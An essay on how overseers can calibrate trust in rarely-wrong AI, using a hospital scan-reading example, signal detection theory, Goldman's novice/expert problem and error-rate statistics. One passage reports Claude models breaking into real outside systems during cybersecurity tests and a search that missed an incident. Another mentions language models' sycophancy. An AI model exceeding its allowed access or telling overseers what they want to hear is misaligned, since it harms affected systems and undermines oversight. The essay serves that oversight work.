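# How overseers can rationally calibrate trust in AI that is rarely wrong

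## What overseers are asked to do, and what changes when errors become rare

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means making people responsible for monitoring an AI system and intervening when its outputs would do harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. An overseer has to decide how far to rely on the AI, when to overrule it and which outputs to check. These are ordinary decisions when the system errs often, because the overseer regularly sees its errors and soon learns where it is weak. If the system errs only once in a thousand answers, the overseer sees almost only correct answers and learns little from them about when it will be wrong.

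Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the overseer's job as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In one of their examples, an AI tool looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist compares the tool's output with the image, judges that the output is wrong and endangers the patient, decides to override it and rewrites the report. A clinical safety officer monitors the figures for the whole hospital, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for some group of patients. The paper calls the radiologist's work real-time oversight and the hospital-wide work systemic oversight. The radiologist can answer most questions about one patient from the image, but systemic oversight needs results from many patients, because a single image reveals little about how well the tool is performing this year.

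### Ten wrong readings in 10,000

Suppose a hospital's AI gives a yes-or-no reading of 10,000 scans a month and gets 10 wrong. A radiologist reviews the readings before anyone acts on them. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, here 0.001. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, so a reviewer who catches 5 of the 10 has a *d* of 0.5. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, so a reviewer who changes 20 of the 9,990 correct readings has an *f* of about 0.002.

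The last two rates come from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to the overseer's task. The two rates usually rise and fall together, because a reviewer who grows more suspicious catches more wrong readings but also overrules more correct ones.

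Nobody in the hospital knows which 10 readings are wrong, or even that there are 10. That number is an assumption made for this example. In practice, the hospital would learn the number of errors slowly, if at all, from biopsies, repeat scans and patients who come back ill.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means the overseer's expectation that the AI will be right. Reliance means acting on the AI's output, whatever the overseer believes about it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people use machines too much or too little, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, which a person acts on only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort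 than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

Overseers may also rely on a tool they don't trust. A radiologist with 300 readings to clear before the end of a shift may accept every one while privately doubting the tool. A manager who looks only at the acceptance rate would conclude that the radiologist trusts it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's real capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. The kind of case matters because an average can hide clusters of errors. If all 10 wrong readings fell among 200 scans of one unusual type, the AI would be wrong on 5% of those and on none of the other 9,800. A reviewer who trusted it at 99.9% on every scan would then trust it too much on the unusual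 ones and slightly too little on the rest. Errors do cluster in real systems. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran a face-matching AI on 100 pairs of photographs from a Glasgow database and 100 from an Arab one. It was right about 93% of the time overall, but 11 of its 14 errors fell on the Arab faces. General-purpose AI is uneven in a less predictable way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems as "jagged", able to do some hard tasks while failing at simpler ones.

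Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding failures of reliance "misuse", relying on automation too much, and "disuse", neglecting it. Both terms are still used. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Their examples of disuse include paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

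Radiologists can trust AI too little as well as too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a meeting at which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates diseased from healthy cases. With the AI's help, the radiologists did no better on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

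### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its risks warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links it to multiple-task load, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The radiologist in the example has reports to dictate and colleagues on the phone, and nothing of interest has appeared in the AI's queue since last week. Because attention is limited, it is sensible to shift some of it away from that queue. This becomes complacency only when the radiologist checks the queue less often than the risk justifies. A missed error does not by itself prove complacency, because a reviewer who sampled the queue exactly as often as the risk justified would still miss some errors.

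Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or relying on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence. Pilots have made both kinds of error in cockpit experiments. With the scans, an error of omission is missing a bleed because the AI answered "no" and the radiologist never looked for one. An error of commission is starting treatment on a false "yes" that the image itself would have contradicted.

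In a grading experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list stating which of the five answers were correct. A label attributed the 5 to either an AI or a colleague. When the work deserved 8, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if the label named an AI, by 22% on the regression estimate (the raw averages, 1.59 points off against 1.39, differ by less). When the work deserved only 2, the label made no significant difference. So the teachers deferred more to the AI than to a colleague only when the mark was too harsh. Even when they thought a colleague had set the 5, they were still more than a point from the fair mark on average, which suggests that much of what looks like automation bias is a tendency to stay close to any mark already given.

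### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem of overseeing machines that rarely fail long before modern AI, using industrial plants and flight decks as examples. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot sustain attention effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and the skills they need to take over fade without use. If the machine was installed because human judgement was inadequate, the person also has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The most successful systems rarely need human intervention, so they may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

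Some three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) restates the central irony for AI: people end up overseeing the systems meant to overcome their imperfections, as happens in parts of medical diagnostics.

Bainbridge's argument doesn't fully apply to the scans. She was writing about operators who must act in seconds or minutes, and she thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. A radiologist can usually look at a scan again, but whether that helps depends on why they missed the error.

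### Three ways for an error to escape

Errors can be so rare that a sample is too small to show how often they occur. Suppose an AI misreads one scan in a thousand, and a panel of experts who never make mistakes re-reads 100 randomly chosen scans a month. The chance that the panel finds no errors in a given month is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. If the AI were ten times worse, the panel would still find none in about 37% of months. The experts already catch every error in the sample, so they need to re-read more scans or find a way to pick those the AI is more likely to have misread.

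Errors can also be too rare to hold attention. A radiologist who reviews 100 readings each working day will see a wrong one about once every two weeks. It may be a mistake that any medical student would spot if told that one of the next five scans was wrong. The work can be redesigned to help, with alarms, shorter spells of review, known errors planted among the real outputs, or fewer and better-chosen cases. Telling the radiologist to concentrate is the easiest measure, but it is unlikely to be enough, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention applied even to highly motivated people.

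Other errors are too difficult for the reviewer to recognise even when looking for them. The radiologist might study the image for ten minutes and still agree with the wrong reading. This resembles the philosopher Alvin Goldman's problem of how a layperson can judge an expert, but specialists face it too. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 48 physicians were given a steadily failing AI for heart sounds, and most did not report noticing the failure. More time and attention do little for such a reviewer. Training may help, as may evidence that does not depend on the same judgement, such as a biopsy, a different kind of scan or the patient's later history.

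Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they ask whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A hospital has to find out which of these is failing before it spends money on a remedy, because fixing one does not fix the others, and one problem can undermine the remedy for another. Suppose the hospital responds to the shortage of errors by re-reading all 10,000 scans, but its reviewers can recognise only half of the wrong readings. They will count 5 of the 10 errors and report half the true error rate. Repeating the exercise every month for a year would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

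### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for judging whether oversight works. It may count as successful if person and AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. When the AI is very good, oversight can meet the second standard and still fail the first. Suppose the AI misreads 10 of 10,000 scans, and the radiologist reviewing them has the same *d* of 0.5 and *f* of 0.002 as before but would misread 3% of scans without AI. The radiologist misses 5 of the AI's 10 errors and turns about 20 of its 9,990 correct readings into mistakes. That leaves about 25 errors, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 300 for the radiologist alone.

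| Who reads the scans | Wrong readings per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 300 |
| AI alone | 10 |
| AI, then the radiologist's review | 25 |

With review, there are far fewer errors than the unaided radiologist would make, but more than twice as many as the AI makes alone, even though the reviewer left 99.8% of the correct readings untouched. Errors rose because the AI had made only 10 mistakes for the reviewer to fix, while changing any of its 9,990 correct readings would add one.

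Experiments with less accurate AI show the same tendency. In Kokje and colleagues' first face-matching experiment, people did better with the AI's predictions than without them, though the gain was doubtful when they were told that the AI was only 70% accurate. But in every condition, at most 40 of the 94 participants were more accurate than the AI alone, even though this AI erred about seventy times as often as the one in the scan example and so left people far more room to improve on it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of health-care teams and found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

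When the AI is the better reader, doing no worse than the unaided person is an easy standard to meet. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can meet it by always following the AI's advice, and asks why, legal and ethical reasons aside, anyone should then involve a human. One answer is that the AI may get worse. If a software fault raises its wrong readings from 10 to 1,000 in a month and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, review corrects 500 wrong readings and spoils 18 correct ones, leaving 518 wrong. That is far fewer than the AI alone would make, but well above the 300 that the radiologist would have made without it. Both comparisons are the reverse of what they were before the fault. The physicians with the heart-sound AI followed this pattern, scoring below the AI while it was reliable and, once it failed, above the AI but below their own unaided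 performance.

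## Judging a source whose answers you cannot check

Whether human review helps or harms depends on how good the AI is, which overseers have to judge without being able to check most of its answers. Laypeople have always had this difficulty with human experts. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig held that laypeople rely on experts blindly, even if they gain knowledge that way. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) looked for reasons a layperson could have for trusting one expert more than another.

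### A novice between two experts

In Goldman's problem, a novice hears two experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to rely on, and can't become an expert before having to decide. Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning that it belongs to their field and the novice can't tell whether it is true. Other statements are exoteric, meaning that the novice can check them. To a patient's family, "the scan shows a small bleed" is esoteric, while "the surgeon operated on Tuesday and found blood" is exoteric.

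A novice can't settle a dispute between two experts by following their reasoning, because it relies on too many premises that the novice can't check. But the novice may still have grounds for thinking one expert reasons better than the other. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can learn whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

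A radiologist overseeing an AI often has no second expert to compare it with, only their own weaker opinion. Unlike Goldman's novice, they can read a scan, which tempts them to grade the AI by their own readings. Philip Kitcher called this method "direct calibration" when scientists use it to rate their colleagues, and it works badly when the grader is the worse reader. Suppose again that the radiologist would misread 3% of scans and the AI 0.1%. If their errors were unrelated, the two would disagree on about 309 of 10,000 scans, and the radiologist would be wrong on about 300 of those. Grading by their own readings, the radiologist would put the AI's error rate at about 3%, thirty times the true figure.

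An overseer with only one source also faces a harder question than Goldman's novice, who only needs to know which expert is more likely to be right. The overseer needs to know *how* likely the AI is to be right, because even the most reliable tool available can be too unreliable to act on.

Some evidence about a source's reliability takes no expertise to assess. Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener then opens their eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a hospital clerk could discover that an AI scan reader had received another patient's images, and could discount its answer without understanding radiology.

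### What an AI's arguments are worth

An argument can persuade a novice directly if they can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman adds an indirect route, in which the novice judges how the experts perform in their debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but a much weaker one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply smoothly too.

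These indirect signs are even less useful for judging an AI. A tool that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no argument to judge, while a language model can produce an argument for almost anything. It also replies to an unexpected objection as quickly as to a familiar one, so its speed is no sign of preparation. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that such signs are reliable even for judging people. He expects well-prepared debaters to appear more convincing than experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Bell (2026), in the philosophy master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also mentions sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If a model backs down when a radiologist objects to its reading, the radiologist has learned little about the scan.

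Checking the AI's answers directly is more promising. When an AI marks the place where it detected blood, the radiologist can look there. This mainly helps catch false alarms, because an AI that detects no blood has no place to mark, and the radiologist would have to search the whole image to find what it missed.

### When agreement adds nothing

A natural next step is to ask a second source. Goldman used probability theory to show when this is worthless. Let H be the claim that a scan shows a bleed, and suppose that a source X says yes. How far this should raise anyone's belief in H depends on a likelihood ratio, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

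P(X says yes | H) ÷ P(X says yes | not H)

Now a second source, Y, says yes too. The ratio for both answers together is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio:

P(Y says yes | X says yes, and H) ÷ P(Y says yes | X says yes, and not H)

This second ratio measures what Y adds. Y's agreement is evidence for the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement adds nothing, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees 80% of the time, or 40%, if they agree just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

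Goldman calls this partial conditional independence. Under full conditional independence, X and Y agree only because each responds to the truth, and neither copies the other or a common source.

Suppose that 500 of the month's 10,000 scans show a bleed and that model X misreads one scan in a thousand, whether or not there is a bleed. On average, X will correctly flag 499.5 scans and wrongly flag 9.5. The hospital then buys model Y, which is equally accurate, and acts only on scans that both models flag.

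| How Y relates to X | How often Y repeats X's false "yes" | False "yes" answers from both, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 9.5 |
| Shares half of X's false alarms | 50% | 4.75 |
| Conditionally independent | 0.1% | 0.0095, or about one in nine years |

Model Y looks equally good in all three rows when judged alone. The hospital could not tell the rows apart by counting how often the models agree, because two models that are each right on 99.9% of yes-or-no scans must agree on at least 99.8% of them, whether or not one copies the other. The hospital would have to find scans that X got wrong and check Y's answers on those, and X gets only 10 wrong a month.

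Goldman was writing about people, but his proof holds whatever X and Y are. Two companies might train models to read scans using the same archive, which radiologists labelled years ago. If those radiologists often mistook old calcium deposits for fresh blood, both models may learn the mistake and agree on it, although neither company copied the other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat human experts' opinions as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person, so independence is a poor assumption.

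Two models are more likely to make the same mistakes when a developer has trained one on the other's outputs, because it learns to give the other's answers, including the wrong ones. Five answers from the same model to the same question may also all stem from one mistake.

A second model that is partly dependent on the first is still somewhat useful, and its disagreement may be more informative than its agreement. In the middle row of the table, Y would contradict a "yes" from X about five times a month and would be correct in about nine out of ten of those cases, whereas an exact copy of X would never contradict it.

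The human reviewer has to meet the same condition. A radiologist with a *d* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.002 agrees with 50% of the AI's wrong readings and 99.8% of its correct ones. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that a reading is correct by 0.998 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, much as the half-dependent model's agreement does for a "yes". If *d* equaled *f*, the radiologist would agree with wrong readings as often as with correct ones, so their agreement would not change the odds.

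Goldman describes two ways for Y to avoid being a mere reflector. Y can reach an answer by a separate route, like a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's verdict. Or Y can start from X's reasons, look hard for objections that X never considered, and agree only if they fail. The second way is easier to get wrong. The Greek teachers could have looked for objections to the mark already on the page, but they stayed close to it.

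Counting how many sources agree can therefore mislead. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable and independent people may outweigh a larger group whose members follow their leaders, and says he would not favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. By the same reasoning, a single biopsy could outweigh ten models that were trained on the same archive and all detect no tumour.

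### Certificates and interests

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. The closest equivalents for an AI are a regulator's clearance, a published benchmark score or a hospital's own acceptance test. These are only as reliable as the testing behind them, and they support fewer conclusions than a doctor's licence does. A doctor who passes an examination has probably learned things that will also help with cases the examination left out, but it is riskier to assume this of an AI with "jagged" abilities.

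A certificate also covers only the version of a model that someone tested. Goldman allows proven experts to pass credit on to their students, because the students have probably acquired the same information and methods. There is less reason to pass a model's credit on to a new version if the update changed its answers on kinds of scan that nobody retested.

Trusting a certificate should mean trusting the people who did the testing. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a widely accepted view of how scientists work together. In this view, scientists depend on results they cannot check, so they need to trust one another, and such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Trust in this sense requires more than expecting the AI to be right. A hospital can hold a laboratory accountable for a careless test, but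 it can't hold software accountable.

Testers and vendors may also have their own interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A software company's accuracy figures for its own product deserve similar caution. Such interests are often among the easiest facts for a novice to discover, but knowing about them only helps the hospital decide which figures to doubt. It doesn't help a radiologist find the ten wrong readings.

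Bias in the AI itself is harder to find. Bell suggests that the counterpart of an expert's bias is an inappropriate gap in the training data. If developers left out scans of children, no payment or conflict of interest would reveal the gap. Goldman worried most about biases that affect a whole field, because they make it hard for a novice to know how much weight to give agreement among experts. If every available model were trained only on adult scans, a hospital could consult them all about a child and still have little idea whether to believe them.

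### Answers that become checkable later

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. But scoring an expert's past answers seems to require knowledge the novice lacks.

Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric, meaning a novice cannot check it, only from a particular position, and that position can change. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see. If someone makes many predictions of this kind and they keep turning out right, a novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, Goldman notes that a person who has no idea how to fix an air conditioner can still tell that it works again.

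Some scan readings that nobody can check at first can be checked later. For example, surgery on Thursday can show whether there was blood in a scan that was hard to read on Monday. A hospital that logs each answer when the AI gives it, and later compares the log with what surgeons and pathologists find, can build a track record for the AI without employing anyone who reads scans better than it does.

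Such a record is easy to misread when the answers are yes or no. Goldman's most convincing examples are questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, where lucky guesses are unlikely. But if 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, a program that always said "no" would be right 95% of the time and never find one. The hospital therefore has to score the AI separately on scans with and without a bleed. Grundmann, in a chapter also called *Experts*, warns that people who suspend judgement on nearly everything may be highly reliable in the few judgements they make, but are not experts. An AI could likewise build an excellent record by returning every difficult scan as "uncertain".

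Some answers are also easier to check than others. A "yes" usually leads to treatment or another scan, which soon gives the hospital more evidence about whether the answer was right. After a "no", the patient may go home, and the hospital will hear of a missed bleed only if the patient comes back or another hospital reports it. Even the outcomes it sees can be ambiguous. Levy observes that new brake pads that work well are evidence that a mechanic can fit them, but poor evidence that the car needed them. Similarly, a patient who recovers after unnecessary treatment may look like a success for the AI that recommended it.

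Novices may never be able to check some answers. Levy's example is the effect of lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, where experts still disagree about how to weigh the deaths prevented against the economic and psychological harm. He notes that researchers have not even settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality. An AI could advise governments on such questions for years without earning a track record that a novice could check. Levy accepts that he can tell when ChatGPT has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all, but a good AI's rare errors usually look just like its correct answers.

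A hospital can use statistics to work out how many checked answers it needs, but philosophers disagree about whether even a long, clean record is enough when nobody can explain how the AI reaches its answers. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) reports that Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. A good record gives an overseer reason to rely on the AI for scans like those already checked. Opacity matters more when a scan is unlike them, because nobody can examine the AI's method to see whether it still applies.

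### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy agrees that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence and that the evidence is often useful, but he objects that novices lack the expertise to use it well enough to justify trust from scratch. For example, agreement among experts counts only if it is sufficiently independent, but all scientists depend on one another, and the proper amount of deference differs between fields. A biologist who accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust isn't a slavish follower. An outsider would have to know a great deal about glaciology to tell whether glaciologists defer to each other too much.

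The other kinds of evidence are similarly hard to use when a dispute has lasted for years. Both sides can usually cite people with excellent credentials. Climate sceptics have financial interests, but they accuse climate scientists of having them too. Levy compares the novice with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement on a question outside their own field. If trespassing experts are unreliable, he argues, novices who judge between experts will be at least as unreliable. In practice, people extend trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to the claims it publishes. Someone who starts by trusting bad sources will extend that trust just as carefully.

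The objection applies most directly to agreement between models. To judge whether two models that read scans are independent, a hospital would have to know what data each learned from and whether one learned from the other. Radiologists have no special training in assessing this, and the developers may not disclose the information.

One reply Levy considers is that judging between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the judge can build on what both sides accept. This has some force with scans. If two tools disagree about a bright spot, but both companies accept that it must be either blood or calcium, the radiologist only has to find a test that distinguishes the two. A reviewer of Levy's paper suggested that novices could look for long-standing patterns of training and citation, which experts have and unreliable dissenters lack. Levy answers that novices can use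 these patterns to identify cranks but not sophisticated imitators, who will blame gatekeeping for their missing citations. Language models make his answer more worrying, since they learn from experts' writing and can reproduce its style in a wrong answer.

Levy's argument is weaker against track records. His main examples are disputes in which the two sides disagree, sometimes dishonestly, about what the record is. He admits that outsiders can easily understand some records, but says that disputes with such records tend not to last, because people have already used the record to settle them. That may be true of old disputes, but it doesn't apply to an AI that a hospital installed last month, which has no record yet. The hospital can also decide in advance what will count as an error, which a novice watching a public dispute about climate change can't do.

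Even so, the hospital would be extending trust to its surgeons and pathologists, relying on them to report correctly what they found. This seems acceptable if it has better reasons to trust them than to trust the AI, and Levy himself says that extended trust isn't groundless. The danger is that the hospital may rely on AI to check AI. If it scored one model against labels that a similar model had produced, it would learn how well the two agree but little about how often either is right.

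Levy would rather improve the conditions under which people decide whom to trust than teach novices to decide better. He compares today's situation with the growth of trade between strangers, when buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation and societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules. This is a reason for a hospital to judge how far to trust an AI tool itself, rather than leave that to whichever radiologist is on shift. One radiologist sees few wrong readings and rarely learns what happened to the patient, whereas the hospital can gather outcomes from every department and share them with other hospitals that use the same tool.

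### Can an AI be an expert at all?

Goldman's evidence was meant for judging people, and some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to discuss AI in the same terms. They ask whether an AI can be an expert, and whether it can be an epistemic authority, a source whose judgement a person should simply adopt. These questions are easy to confuse, but *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that they are different, and that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority.

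Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But they think a person who successfully uses an AI can form a "hybrid" agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine adds, in its summary of the paper, that an AI alone can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

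Grundmann would not accept understanding as a requirement for expertise. He cites the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many complex problems without proofs. Grundmann argues that Ramanujan was still an expert, and that lay mathematicians should have deferred to him because he was so reliable. Another of Grundmann's examples is a problem for the hybrid. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he has a brilliant friend who instantly answers any mathematical question he asks. Max's beliefs about mathematics are almost always true, yet he is not a mathematician. A radiologist who passes on every reading from the AI is in much the same position.

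Even a radiologist who contributes more than Max may not make the hybrid more accurate than the AI, as the scan example showed. If such a hybrid has more authority than the AI, that authority must come from something other than its accuracy on ordinary scans, such as the radiologist's understanding of the patient or the protection that review gives if the AI gets worse.

Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who knows more than others and shares that knowledge through testimony, which excludes anything without beliefs or intentions. Rico Hauswald proposed changing this definition. As Bell reports, Hauswald's 2025 version covers anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that a person should believe it. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also counts some AI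 systems as authorities, because they have been shown to be reliable and are superior to the people who use them.

People often argue that because laypeople trust specialists whose reasoning they can't follow, they may trust an opaque AI in the same way. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects this argument and disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" deserving the same blind trust. Boisseau's talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon* criticises people who present such systems as capable of "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy between AI and experts was never meant to prove that an AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be a new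 kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn, and thinks they blur the boundary between instruments and agents.

Many of the differences between an AI and a human expert matter little to an overseer. Bell argues that relabelling an AI as an authority wouldn't tell anyone which of two AI systems to believe, because methods for choosing between human experts might not work for machines. He recommends treating the AI as if it were a human witness wherever the differences don't affect the question. Track records, consensus and bias bear on whether a source is likely to be right, whether or not it has beliefs. Sincerity is an exception, because people examine an expert's interests partly to find out whether the expert might lie, and Bell lists sincerity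 among the human traits for which current AI has no counterpart.

The dispute matters more when a hospital has to decide whether an AI's good record still applies after a change, such as buying a new scanner whose images have a different texture. A radiologist who understands why blood looks bright on a CT scan can probably adapt, and colleagues could reasonably expect this. If the AI lacks such understanding, as Ferrario and colleagues believe, its record on the old scanner is much weaker evidence of how it will perform on the new one. Grundmann's view gives the hospital no reason to be less careful, because Ramanujan's success in mathematics showed that he was reliable on the kind of problems he had solved. On either view, the hospital should check a fresh set of readings from the new scanner before relying on the AI as much as it did with the old one.

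## Estimating an error rate from a nearly clean record

Suppose the hospital checks 3,000 readings from its new scanner and finds no errors. An AI that errs once in 100,000 readings would almost always produce such a record, but one that errs once in 1,000 would occasionally produce it too. How much the hospital can conclude depends on how many readings it checked, how many errors its checkers would have noticed, and whether the scans resemble future ones.

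### The rule of three

If every reading has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and one error makes another no more likely, the chance that *n* readings are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The higher the error rate, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line where the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

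p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if *n* independent checked outputs contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean record of 300 readings supports an error rate below 1%, and one of 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. A panel that re-reads 100 scans a month would need two and a half years to check 3,000.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true error rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run of 3,000 would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular AI's error rate is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before it checked.

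An AI's true error rate usually has to be far below the bound for its record to support that bound. The AI in the scan example is wrong on 0.1% of readings, so it would make three errors in 3,000 on average and has only a 5% chance of making none. Even an AI with a tenth of that error rate would have about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 3,000 readings. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 readings. If perfect checkers re-read a month's 10,000 scans and found 10 errors, the 95% range for the true rate would still run from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

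### When checkers miss errors

All these figures assume that the checkers notice every wrong reading. If their detection rate is *d*, the chance that a given reading adds an error to the record is p × d. A clean record therefore limits only that product, and the bound on the error rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the checkers catch 30% of errors, 3,000 clean readings support only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.33%, or 33 wrong readings in 10,000. The hospital would need 10,000 clean readings to support an upper limit of 0.1%.

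| Readings checked, no errors found | Bound if checkers catch all errors | Bound if they catch 50% | Bound if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.033% |

The correction works only if the hospital knows *d*, which it can estimate by planting known errors among the readings. If it assumes that checkers catch 90% of errors when they catch only 30%, it will report a bound that is a third of what it should be.

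In 2026, Anthropic had to correct a search of this kind, which looked for cases where its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

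Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the wider search misses little. A search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful error rate either. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

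### From past answers to future ones

An overseer may care less about a bound than about how likely the next readings are to be right. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it needs a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each possible error rate was before the check. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean readings, each possible rate gets a weight in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, its chance of producing that record. Averaging over the weighted rates gives the chance that the next *m* readings will also be correct:

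(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half, so an AI with 3,000 clean readings has roughly an even chance of getting through another 3,000 without an error.

If the checkers catch only 30% of errors, there is an even chance that they will find none in the next 3,000 readings, but the chance that all of those readings are correct is about 23%.

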